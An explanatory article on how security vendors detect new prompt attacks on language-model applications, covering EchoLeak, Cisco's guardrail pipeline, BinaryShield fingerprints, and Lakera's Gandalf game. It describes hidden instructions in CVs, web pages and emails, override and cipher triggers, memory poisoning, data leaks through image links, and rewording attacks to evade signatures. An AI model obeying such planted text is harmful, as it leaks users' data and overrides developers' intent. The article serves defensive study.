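# Tracking new attacks on generative AI applications with crowd-sourced attack data

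## What a zero-day is in an application built on a language model

A language-model application is software that sends instructions and outside text to a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, and uses the output. Support chatbots are the familiar example, but assistants that sort email or write code carry more risk because they can often read private files and take actions. People attack these applications mostly by writing text. A company with one chatbot sees only the attempts against that chatbot, so security vendors build defences from crowd-sourced attack data, which pools attempts from many customers, public games and competitions, and scans of the web. Vendors hope, among other things, that this data will help them with zero-days, which are weaknesses or attack techniques for which the defender has no protection when someone first uses them.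 The term comes from ordinary software and only partly fits language models.

### Instructions and outside text in one input

When a user asks an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a web page, the application combines the text of the page with the user's request and sends both to the model as a single input, the prompt. The prompt usually also contains the developer's standing instructions. Microsoft (2025) traces the security problem to this combining of text. Whoever controls the page controls part of the prompt, and the model may treat a sentence from the page as an instruction. An attacker can format that sentence to be invisible on the screen.

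Nothing inside the model keeps the parts of its input separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older weakness in websites, where text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which mark the visitor's text as data so the database can never execute it. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only computes the most likely next token (a fragment of text) from everything before it. David C therefore thinks that nobody may ever fully remove the weakness from language models.

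His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The developer's instruction tells the model to judge whether a candidate meets the requirements, and the CV follows as data. A candidate may get an interview by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it.

The hidden line is a prompt attack, which is any text input intended to make a language-model application act against its developer's intent. The attack is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in a web page, email or document that someone else's application then processes. In an indirect attack, the person using the application is usually the victim.

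Two narrower terms overlap with "prompt attack", and people use them inconsistently. A prompt injection is a prompt attack that overrides the application's instructions. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. But *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Ho's article for Microsoft, applies "jailbreak" to every direct prompt attack. Some researchers use "prompt injection" only for indirect attacks, which is why Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) prefer "prompt attack" as the general term in *Gandalf the Red*, a paper from the security company Lakera. Two vendors' counts of "jailbreaks" may cover different kinds of attack, so it is worth checking their definitions before comparing them.

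Pfister and colleagues also split an attack into two parts. The payload is what the attacker wants done, which in the CV example is the approval. The trigger is whatever makes the model more likely to do it, such as a claim that earlier instructions no longer apply, a role-playing frame, or a cipher that disguises the request. Attackers can combine triggers and payloads freely, so a detector that recognises only requests to steal data will miss an attack that uses the same trigger with a harmless test sentence.

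A technique is a way of attacking, and it is found mostly in the trigger. A variant is a reworded or edited copy of an attack that uses the same technique.

### Three things that people call a zero-day

In ordinary software, a zero-day is defined fairly precisely. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a vulnerability before its public disclosure. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google, uses a slightly different definition, in which attackers must have exploited the vulnerability before a patch was publicly available. Google tracked 90 such cases in 2025, and all of them now have a patch. Under either definition, a zero-day involves a specific flaw in a specific product. The flaw usually has a number in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it stops being a zero-day on a specific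 date, when it is disclosed or patched.

For AI products the word covers at least three different things.

One kind is a conventional code flaw in software that happens to contain AI. *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), an advisory from the makers of the website software Drupal, describes a chatbot module that did not clean its output properly, so malicious script could reach a visitor's browser. The attacker needed a prompt injection to exploit the flaw, but the mistake was in the code and of a type programmers have known how to fix for decades. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI likewise had to fix how ChatGPT displays web page previews.

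The term "zero-day" can also mean a flaw in how one application connects its model to data and to the outside world. In the best-known case, EchoLeak, an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without a click from the user. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the flaw's discovery by the security researchers Aim Labs to January 2025, Microsoft's full fix to May, and its publication as CVE-2025-32711 to 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft filed it as "AI command injection" and rated it critical. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called the technique an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The new part was a working path through this product, which Microsoft could close by itself.

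The remaining meaning of "zero-day" is a new technique that existing detectors miss across many applications at once. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*. They work at Cisco, which sells guardrails, which are separate detection layers that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. For them, a zero-day is an attack of a kind missing from the detector's training data, so the detector often misclassifies it. They know of no approach that prevents such attacks.

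Any study of pooled attack data is mainly about new techniques. A software maker can fix its own code or application from one good bug report, but a detector needs examples of what it must recognise, and the first examples of a new technique may appear at any one of thousands of organisations.

The distinction between a variant and a zero-day is less clear than it sounds. A reworded version of a known attack is by definition a variant. Yet David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack, so a filter that looks for a known phrase will miss most of them. In late 2026 TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reported that Copilot had rejected a direct instruction and then followed one that researchers had presented as a routine business requirement. Whether to call that a variant or a new trigger is partly a matter of taste. In practice, the defender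 needs to know whether the guardrail in place catches it, and that differs from one guardrail to the next. A zero-day in this sense is therefore always relative to some detector, unlike a bug in Windows, which exists regardless of who is looking for it.

A known technique can also arrive through a new channel. Microsoft found over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. They were meant to make a visitor's assistant favour the company in later answers. A detector might well recognise such text if the application passed it on. Any gap is in which inputs the application sends to the detector, so more training examples would not close it.

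Memory poisoning is a more borderline case. An attacker plants an item in an assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant acts on it weeks later in an unrelated conversation. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a threat analyst who says the item may be an instruction or merely a false fact. A planted instruction looks like an ordinary indirect attack on the day it arrives, so a guardrail may catch it then. The label "new technique" seems fair for a false fact, which may contain nothing that resembles an attack.

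The clearest case of a zero-day is a trigger unlike anything in the detector's training data. For example, the first attack written in cipher would be new to a detector trained only on readable attempts at persuasion. Most real attacks probably fall somewhere between this and a simple rewording of a known attack, which is one reason to be careful with any vendor's count of "new" techniques.

### Why "patched" means less

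Microsoft divides its defences into deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model outputs, and probabilistic ones, which lower the attack's chance of success. Correcting the Drupal module is a deterministic defence. So is removing a route by which data can leave, as Microsoft did after the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Copilot could leak data through image links. Google went further in response to a leak named GeminiJack and separated two of its products, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

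Updating a detector makes similar attacks less likely to get through but does not guarantee that they will be blocked. Microsoft, for example, continually retrains its classifier, Prompt Shields, as new techniques appear. If an update cuts an attack's success rate to 1 per cent and the attacker sends 100 rewordings, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that. Pfister and colleagues account for repeated attempts by scoring a defence by the share of attackers who never get through in a whole session.

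Deterministic fixes are limited because each one covers a single route. The three Copilot flaws in TechRadar's report resembled EchoLeak, but the researchers got data out through other trusted Microsoft services. Microsoft has patched all three. SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Copilot, appeared in June 2026, between EchoLeak and these three flaws. The Next Web described it as a chain of three bugs. The repairs closed individual routes, but the model still processes a stranger's text and its owner's instructions in the same way. Microsoft tells developers to design their systems expecting some attacks to succeed.

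When an application built on a language model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can patch it for every customer at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak this way, and customers had nothing to install. A Windows patch protects only the machines whose owners apply it, and some owners take years.

### What a detector gets wrong

Because the effect of a detector update is a matter of degree, vendors describe updates with two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs the detector wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses.

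Suppose a support chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector flags 80 of the attacks and 99 of the 9,900 harmless messages. The false negative rate is 20 per cent and the false positive rate is only 1 per cent, yet more than half of the 179 alarms are false. Attacks are usually much rarer than this in real traffic, so Swanda and colleagues stress that a commercial detector needs a very low false positive rate. A vendor can always catch more attacks by flagging more messages, but Pfister and colleagues note that a defence that blocks everything is perfectly secure and makes the application unusable.

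False negative rates are harder to measure than false positive rates. Customers complain about false positives, but they can't report a missed attack that nobody noticed, so a vendor can estimate its false negative rate only on attacks it already knows about. A new technique therefore raises the actual rate without changing the estimate.

### The antivirus precedent

Antivirus makers had the same blind spot. To measure how long zero-day attacks had run before anyone knew of them, Bilge and Dumitras went back through records that the antivirus company Symantec had gathered from its customers' computers.

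The researchers started with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows software, and matched each one to Symantec's corresponding virus detections. They collected the digital fingerprint of every file that had triggered one of those detections from the company's telemetry, the records that its products send back. Then they searched for those fingerprints in a separate log of about 300 million distinct program files, both harmless and malicious, that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. The log covered only customers who had agreed to share this data. If a malicious file appeared in the log before the vulnerability it exploited was publicly disclosed, that was a zero-day attack.

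The search found 18 zero-day vulnerabilities, 11 of which had no previously reported zero-day attack. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as lower bounds, since an attack may have begun before its first trace in the log. Attacks on 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so a much smaller pool would probably have missed many of them. Public archives of attack code were little help because they gave a release date for only four of the 18. Those four dates all fell within a day of disclosure, when working attacks had already been in circulation for at least eight months.

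Eighteen cases is a small sample, and customers of one antivirus company may differ from everyone else. According to a follow-up article, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013), Symantec's analysts reported 43 zero-days for the same four years, and the search missed about eight known ones a year.

The 2012 search is an encouraging precedent for using pooled data to find prompt attacks, but its method is less promising. Records pooled from ordinary customers contained attacks that specialists had overlooked for months. However, the search worked backwards from vulnerabilities already identified and depended on exact copies of files. Most of the zero-days it missed used malware that changed its file with every infection, and an attacker can make the same kind of change to a prompt by rewriting it with little effort. The search also relied on a log of files that had looked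 harmless when they arrived. A guardrail vendor doing the same would have to keep its customers' unflagged prompts, which are mostly private conversations.

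## How security vendors turn observed attacks into protection

A guardrail vendor that cannot keep its customers' private conversations has to find new attacks partly by other means. Swanda and colleagues described Cisco's approach in their September 2025 paper. They know of no similar account of a threat-intelligence team that works specifically on attacks against AI. Cisco's system takes many of its new attacks from research papers and security news. It uses customers' records mainly to check and correct the resulting protection, so it is less crowd-sourced than one might expect.

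### From a research paper to an analyst

Suppose researchers post a paper about a new prompt attack. The attack is a template, a fixed passage of text with a gap where an attacker can insert any forbidden request. The steps that follow are the ones Cisco takes with such attacks.

Every night a program collects the last 24 hours of research preprints, security blog posts, vulnerability database entries and feeds from other threat-intelligence companies. It discards duplicates, then extracts and summarises the text of the rest. Analysts can add items by hand, and Cisco's own researchers pass on attacks they have discovered. The paper on the template should therefore reach Cisco within about a day if it appears in a source the program covers.

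Analysts have time for only some of this material, so the program scores each item against a list of priorities. Each entry on the list has a score and is either a model or application that attackers might target or a technique they might use. Indirect prompt injection, for instance, scores high because attackers use it often and it can do a lot of damage. Staff revise the list regularly and can add temporary entries that last 30, 60 or 90 days.

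The formula for an item's priority is

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

where:

- T is the average priority score of the techniques that the item describes.
- M is the average priority score of the models or applications affected.
- S is the credibility of the source. Preprints score low here because they have not gone through peer review and are sometimes theoretical.
- E is the ease of implementation. It combines how easily attackers could use the attack, whether a signature could catch it, and whether anyone has released attack examples or code for generating them.

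Swanda and colleagues give a range of 0 to 5 for P but none for the separate terms. If each term also runs from 0 to 5, the highest possible total is (5 + 2.5 + 5 + 2.5) / 3 = 5, which matches the top of the range for P. Their printed definition of T mentions affected models as well as techniques, which would count the models twice. They probably meant techniques alone, since that is how they use T when explaining the weights.

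Suppose the template belongs to a top-priority technique (T = 5), affects widely used models (M = 4), comes from a preprint (S = 2) and is easy to copy (E = 4). Its priority is (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.67. If the same attack came from a source with top credibility (S = 5), its priority would be 4.67, because Cisco would have better reason to believe that it works, not because it would be more dangerous.

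The formula puts zero-days at a disadvantage because a technique that is not on the priority list gets the lowest score by default. If the template were so unusual that it fitted no listed technique, and the lowest score is 0, its priority would fall to (0 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2. Items below a certain threshold, which Swanda and colleagues do not disclose, go into an archive. They openly favour attacks that resemble known ones, since nobody can predict which new attacks people will use, and an analyst can add an overlooked item by hand. Even so, the automatic part of the process is best at finding new examples of threats that already concern Cisco.

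The ease term has a similar effect. An attack that no signature can catch and for which no examples exist scores lower than an otherwise identical attack that is easier to defend against. P is therefore more an estimate of where an analyst's time will be useful than a measure of danger. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody takes a low score to mean that an attack is harmless.

If the template scores high enough, it joins the analysts' queue. When an analyst picks it up, a language model drafts a report on how the attack works, how often it reportedly succeeds, what skills it requires and how one might detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original paper because Swanda and colleagues do not trust the model to get the details right on its own. The analyst also looks through earlier reports to see whether existing protection already covers the attack, and considers which harmless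 prompts a new rule might block by mistake.

### Signatures first, models later

The quickest protection is a signature, a hand-written text pattern that matches a known attack. Cisco writes its signatures in YARA, a tool that malware researchers use to identify and classify malicious files. A YARA rule can combine several patterns with conditions, so that it matches only when, for example, two particular phrases occur in the same prompt. Signatures work well against attack templates, whose fixed text stays the same whatever request the attacker inserts, but they do little against paraphrases.

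Cisco also has detection models, which learn from examples and catch reworded attacks much better than signatures do. It still releases the signature first because its effect is easy to predict. Engineers can run a new rule over all the prompts that Cisco has stored and list every one it would newly block. Retraining a model is riskier because it can shift the scores of prompts unrelated to the new attack, so a customer's routine request that used to pass may be blocked.

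The signature goes through three stages before it protects all customers. Engineers first compare the old and new sets of signatures on the stored prompts and investigate any unexpected differences. They then install the new set in a test environment and scan a large collection of prompts with the complete guardrail. The scan is fast and needs little computation because the detection models have not changed, so the system can reuse the scores it calculated for those prompts earlier. Finally, they release the signature to customers gradually.

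In the meantime, other staff prepare to retrain the models. They write the new technique as a plug-in for a program that generates attacks by applying the technique to each request in a stored collection of harmful requests. With 2,000 stored requests, one plug-in would produce 2,000 examples of the template attack, possibly before any criminal has used it. The same program can disguise requests or spread an attack over several turns of a conversation. Swanda and colleagues value the program because Cisco does not have to wait for enough real examples to accumulate. However, generated attacks may resemble each other more than real ones do, so a detector that recognises them well could still miss real attacks.

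Every example also needs a label marking it as an attack or as harmless. Cisco combines verdicts from several language models, human reviewers and signatures with any label that came with the data. Using several sources matters because a detector that learned from only one labelling tool could never do better than that tool. The labels on harmless prompts have to be especially accurate. Suppose a vendor wants a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 200 of the prompts labelled harmless are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag those attacks, so its measured false positive rate would be five times the target. The vendor would have to recheck the labels to tell this detector from a bad one.

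Releasing a retrained model takes days to weeks. Cisco first tests it alongside the current version on selected prompts, and the threat-intelligence team and the model's owners examine the cases where the two versions disagree. If the new model keeps making the same mistake, they may correct it with a signature. They then run the new version in shadow mode, where it processes live traffic alongside the old version but its verdicts do not affect customers. If the figures look acceptable, Cisco gradually moves customers to the new version.

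Versions are immutable once in use, so each update is installed as a new version next to the old one. If the new version starts blocking harmless prompts, Cisco can roll back by sending a customer's traffic to the old version, which is still running unchanged. Engineers can also ship unrelated software fixes without waiting for weeks of detection tests, because those fixes do not touch the detectors in use.

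Vendors release updates this cautiously because a small rise in the false positive rate can block many harmless prompts. If a customer sends a million harmless prompts a day and an update raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the guardrail will block 5,000 of them instead of 1,000. Swanda and colleagues point to past accidents in the security industry, including CrowdStrike's update of July 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. A crash is a different failure from a rise in false positives, but it is also a good reason not to update every customer at once.

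### What customers contribute

Customers contribute data mainly through telemetry, which is one of Cisco's sources. Cisco receives the guardrail's verdicts and, "when allowed", the prompts. It removes or reduces personal information where applicable.

| Input | Where it comes from | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail verdicts | Customers | Monitoring releases and reviewing hits and misses |
| Prompts, "when allowed" | Customers | Human review, labelling and testing |
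| Papers, blogs and threat feeds | Public and commercial sources | Finding new techniques |
| Attack datasets | Public sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Training and testing |
| Generated attacks and translations | Cisco | Training and testing |

Security vendors can discover new attack techniques in their customers' traffic. Cisco gives human reviewers a sample of the prompts that its guardrail flagged or nearly flagged, weighted toward those that look risky or unusual, and the reviewers sometimes notice a pattern that fits no existing category. An attack that the guardrail confidently scores as harmless is much less likely to enter this sample. Cisco partly makes up for this by also running stored prompts through other companies' guardrails. If another product flags a prompt that Cisco's did not, the prompt may be an attack, but this comparison can't reveal attacks that every product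 misses.

If a customer does not share prompts, Cisco can still see that a new version flags more of that customer's traffic, but it cannot read the flagged prompts to find out whether they are attacks. Its engineers have to judge the version by its behaviour on synthetic prompts and on prompts captured earlier.

Swanda and colleagues write that enterprise use has validated the system, but they publish no detection rates or response times. The only timings they give are that collection runs nightly and that releasing a model takes days to weeks. They do not report how long an item waits in the analysts' queue or how long it takes to release a finished signature, so readers cannot calculate the time from an attack's first use until customers are protected against it. The paper is good evidence of how a careful vendor organises this work, but much weaker evidence that the work stops new attacks.

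Lakera, the company behind *Gandalf the Red*, relies more on crowd-sourced attacks. It says the attacks people try in its public game, Gandalf, provide data for the guardrail it sells. Check Point, a much larger security company, announced in September 2025 that it was buying Lakera, which could bring the guardrail to many more customers. Like Cisco's, Lakera's claims about this process are a vendor's claims about its own product and should be given about the same weight.

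### Matching prompts against past attacks

Application developers can run a small version of this loop themselves. Swanda wrote Vigil, an open-source scanner that applies YARA rules to prompts, before the Cisco system existed. Vigil can also compare each incoming prompt with a store of past attacks, as can Rebuff, an open-source tool from Protect AI.

Both tools make this comparison using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A reworded attack should therefore be close to the stored original even if the two share few words. This method catches much of what a signature misses, but its mistakes are less predictable. For example, a harmless question about prompt attacks may also be close to a stored attack.

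Rebuff can add attacks to its own store. It places a random string, called a canary token, in the developer's instructions. If the string appears in the model's answer, the user has evidently got the model to reveal those instructions, and Rebuff saves the embedding of the user's prompt. Because the canary detects the result of an attack, it can catch a technique that no detector recognises. But it catches only attacks that leak the instructions, and only after they have succeeded.

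A developer who uses such a tool alone learns only from attacks on one application. Pooling many developers' stored embeddings would help, but researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from embeddings, so sharing them can come close to sharing the prompts.

### Sharing fingerprints instead of prompts

Even two departments of the same company may be unable to share data about attacks. Microsoft runs business assistants, consumer chatbots and coding tools as separate services with separate logs, and privacy rules prevent one service from passing its users' prompts to another. Gill, Isak and Dressman of Microsoft warn in *BinaryShield* (2025) that an attack detected in one service may have gone unnoticed in another for months. A cloud provider with many business customers has the same problem because it must keep their logs separate.

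Antivirus companies dealt with this decades ago by sharing fingerprints of malicious files, but ordinary file fingerprints match only exact copies. The BinaryShield method makes fingerprints that stay similar when someone rewords an attack. Its designers hope these fingerprints do not reveal what the user wrote.

When a service's guardrail flags a prompt, software first replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. This matters because some flagged prompts are false alarms from ordinary users. A model then computes an embedding of the redacted text, which was a list of 768 numbers in the main tests.

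Next, the software turns each of the embedding's 768 numbers into one bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. This removes most of the detail in the embedding, but two texts with similar embeddings will still agree on most of their bits.

Finally, the software flips some bits at random. The idea comes from randomised response, a technique from the 1960s for asking people embarrassing questions in surveys. If each person sometimes gives a random answer, no single answer proves anything, but a researcher can still estimate the total. BinaryShield keeps each bit with probability

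p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. The number α sets the balance between privacy and usefulness. At α = 0 a bit is as likely to flip as to stay, so the fingerprint is pure noise. At α = 2, which Gill and colleagues use in their main tests, p is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88 per cent. On average about 92 of the 768 bits flip.

The service sends the resulting fingerprint to the other services, along with some details it does not treat as private, such as the region and the tools the model used. Each recipient puts the prompts in its own logs through the same steps, including the random flips, and compares the results with the fingerprint it received, so both sides of the comparison contain noise.

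When two services receive the same prompt, each makes its own noisy fingerprint. The two fingerprints disagree on a bit only if exactly one service flipped it, which happens with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 21 per cent. They will therefore differ in about 161 of the 768 bits. The smaller figure of 92 is the distance between a noisy fingerprint and its noise-free original, which the service never sends out.

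Two unrelated fingerprints should differ in about 384 bits, half the total, if their bits are random. Real unrelated prompts may be somewhat closer, since English sentences may have a few bits in common. The number of differing bits varies little, with a standard deviation of 11 to 14, so identical prompts are easy to tell from unrelated ones despite the noise. A paraphrase falls in between, because some of its bits differ before anyone adds noise. The recipient counts two fingerprints as a match if they differ in fewer bits than some threshold. In a test where a language model had replaced ten words of each attack with synonyms, the best threshold was 276.

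### How well BinaryShield worked

Gill and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to alter real attacks from a public collection, replacing between one and 20 words in some versions and fully paraphrasing others. They then tested whether BinaryShield could match each attack with its altered version. For comparison they used SimHash, an older kind of fingerprint that reflects the words in a text more than its meaning. They reported F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of claimed matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches found).

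BinaryShield and SimHash were both almost perfect with up to ten words replaced. With 20 replaced, BinaryShield scored 0.99 and SimHash 0.96. The gap was much larger on full paraphrases, where BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77. This comparison matters most because paraphrasing is the easiest way to get around a signature.

The task would be harder in practice than the score of 0.94 suggests. Half of the test pairs were true matches, and half were unrelated harmless prompts. BinaryShield's precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 imply that it wrongly matched about 8 per cent of the unrelated pairs. If a service compared one fingerprint with a log of 100,000 harmless prompts at the same threshold, it would get about 8,000 false matches. The service would need a much stricter threshold, and would then miss more paraphrases.

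In a second, more realistic test, Gill and colleagues hid the attacks among real chatbot conversations in logs of up to 100,000 entries. They used each attack as a query and ranked the log entries by similarity. For this test they used longer embeddings from OpenAI. In the largest log, the correct match came first for 79.2 per cent of the attacks, compared with 85.3 per cent for unprotected embeddings, and was among the first five for 92.9 per cent. In a log of 10,000 entries, it came first for 81.1 per cent, so performance does not seem to fall quickly as logs grow.

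However, ranking does not address the problem of false matches, because BinaryShield would still put something first in a log that contained no related attack. An analyst who can look at five candidates per search may not mind, but those candidates are private prompts, and someone inside that service needs permission to read them.

Gill and colleagues also varied the noise, using a log of 50,000 entries. The middle columns of the table below are calculated from the formula, and the last column gives their results.

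| α | Bits kept | Bits that differ between two noisy copies of one fingerprint | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 30% | 73% |
| Original embeddings, no protection | – | – | 86% |

At α = 0.1, two copies of the same fingerprint are as far apart as two unrelated ones, so the search fails. Search improves most as α rises from 0.75 to 1.5. Gill and colleagues suggest an α of 2 to 2.5 for sharing inside a company, where other safeguards also apply, but leave the final choice to each organisation's privacy team.

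Privacy at those settings is harder to judge than accuracy because the formal guarantee applies to each bit separately. At α = 2, a published bit is at most 7.4 times as likely under one true value as under the other. But someone trying to work out which of two prompts produced a fingerprint can combine the evidence from every bit in which the two differ, and unrelated prompts differ in hundreds of bits. In particular, anyone who has the fingerprints and suspects that a user typed a certain sentence can put that sentence through the same steps and look for a match. The system finds attacks the same way, so a setting that improves detection also makes such guesses easier to confirm.

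Recovering a prompt that nobody has guessed should be much harder, because the signs and the noise destroy so much information. Gill and colleagues did not test how much harder, and they tested only English prompts. They could not test the extra details about tools and regions because no such public data exists.

The paraphrases are another weak point, since GPT-4o wrote them in one pass. Gill and colleagues checked 500 of the attacks against a model protected by Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which detected 80.4 per cent of the originals and 78.0 per cent of the paraphrases. They conclude that the paraphrases are as potent as the originals, but the figures are more direct evidence that the rewording hardly affected the detector. An attacker who kept rewriting a prompt until it got through would produce a quite different text, and its fingerprint might be much further from the original's.

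BinaryShield offers a way to look back through records that seemed harmless when they arrived, a problem that the antivirus search of 2012 left open. A service could keep fingerprints of all its prompts for a month and search them whenever another service reports an attack. For a company with ten services and 100 million prompts a day, Gill and colleagues estimate that the fingerprints would take up 111 gigabytes per service, compared with 7.1 terabytes for ordinary embeddings. Searching 100,000 entries for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds with fingerprints and 14.52 seconds with embeddings. At least one service still has to notice the attack, because the others search only after they receive its fingerprint.

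### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main working scheme for sharing such information among AI companies. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that in March 2025 they agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), attackers, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

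The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that these have helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many attacks members exchange or how quickly they act on them. Any benefit could still reach many people, because an improved model protects every application built on it. However, the Forum is mainly concerned with large-scale danger to the public, so little of the shared material may apply to a company worried about hidden instructions in its customers' emails. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other developers of advanced models, but has not announced a similar plan for guardrail vendors or ordinary businesses.

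In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, much as aviation staff report safety problems to a system run by NASA. A neutral body would analyse the reports, warn those affected and, where appropriate, publish tests and detection rules that anyone could use.

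The Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 120 member organisations. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that the Linux Foundation took it over from Nvidia in September 2026. The exchange is still only a proposal. Participants would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

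If SAFE succeeds, it will still collect different data from what vendors pool now. A guardrail vendor gathers attempted attacks in bulk, and most of them presumably fail. SAFE would gather incidents, which are rarer but come with an explanation of what went wrong. An analyst could write a signature from one well-documented incident, but retraining a detector usually takes many more examples. Vendors could generate those examples from the incident, as Cisco already does with published papers. If detection rules are published, attackers could also test their prompts against them before an attack. The Frontier Model Forum reduces that risk by keeping its exchanges confidential, but this means far fewer defenders can use the information.

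The United States government has been slower to set up something similar. In January 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information about threats to AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan later called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Industries such as finance and healthcare already have these centres, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first devoted to a technology. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (February 2026) reported that officials were still working on it and did not want to duplicate what companies already had.

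The government moved faster on ordinary software flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, a joint project of three departments announced in July 2026. AI companies, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure will use it to avoid searching for the same vulnerabilities twice and to decide which to fix first. Defenses against prompt attacks would be harder to coordinate this way, because each participant would still have to update its own guardrail.

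## Attacks gathered from games, competitions and bug bounties

A vendor can collect attacks without reading private conversations by inviting people to attack a system. Lakera does this with Gandalf, a public web game in which a chatbot guards a password and players try to extract it. Researchers have built similar games, and some companies pay outsiders for every working attack they report. Organisers don't have to separate these attacks from customers' harmless messages, because all participants are attacking on purpose. However, players pursue the goal the organiser sets, and they may have little in common with people who attack a bank's support chatbot.

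### A password that labels the data

Lakera put the game Gandalf online in May 2023. The model's instructions contain a secret password. A player sends prompts until they think they know the password, then types it into a separate box. A correct guess takes them to a level with a different or stronger defence. By the time Pfister and colleagues described the game, more than a million players had submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

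In most collections of attacks, a reader can often tell from a logged prompt that its writer meant to attack, but not whether the attack worked, especially if the model's output contained the secret in disguised form. In Gandalf, a correct guess shows that the player got the password, even if the model's answer disguised it.

This label applies to a whole session, which is one player's attempts at one level. A player may collect hints from five answers and then guess the password, in which case no single prompt succeeded. When Pfister and colleagues analyse individual prompts, they use the last prompt of each session as an approximation. Success on the easiest level is also weak evidence of a successful attack, because GPT-3.5 with no defence in place revealed the password in 3.9 per cent of its replies to ordinary questions.

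### The randomised study

When a game's levels get harder, only the better players reach the later defences, which makes the defences hard to compare. Lakera therefore ran a randomised version of its game Gandalf from 1 October to 7 November 2024, collecting 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 users.

The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three settings. The settings were an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot that was supposed to discuss only wizards, and a tool that summarised whatever the player submitted, which imitates an indirect attack hidden in a document. At first the game assigned players to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 in a 6:3:1 ratio. On 23 October Lakera changed the proportions to get more data where it had least.

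Every player began with level A, which had no defences, and level B, which had weak ones. Three middle levels followed in random order, and the last level, D, combined the defences of those three.

Pfister and colleagues judge a defence by two numbers. The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never get through in a session. The session completion rate is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. If every session has only one message, the session completion rate is one minus the false positive rate.

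Gandalf has no ordinary users, so its data can't show how often attacks occur in normal traffic or how many harmless messages a defence would block. Pfister and colleagues therefore took 1,000 harmless prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and wrote another 60 that were legitimate but looked suspicious, such as questions about ciphers or keeping passwords safe. The table gives the results for GPT-4 in the open-ended setting.

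| Level | Defence | Attacker failure rate | Ordinary prompts wrongly blocked | Suspicious-looking prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 11% | – | – |
| B | A one-sentence instruction to keep the password secret | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| C1 | B plus a filter for certain words | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2 | B plus a second model call that checks the exchange | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
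| C3 | A long, detailed instruction | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| D | C1, C2 and C3 together | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Level D looks weaker than C3, even though it includes C3's defence, because its attackers were much more skilled. They had all beaten C3 and the other two middle levels before reaching D. Randomising the order of the middle levels makes them comparable with each other but not with D.

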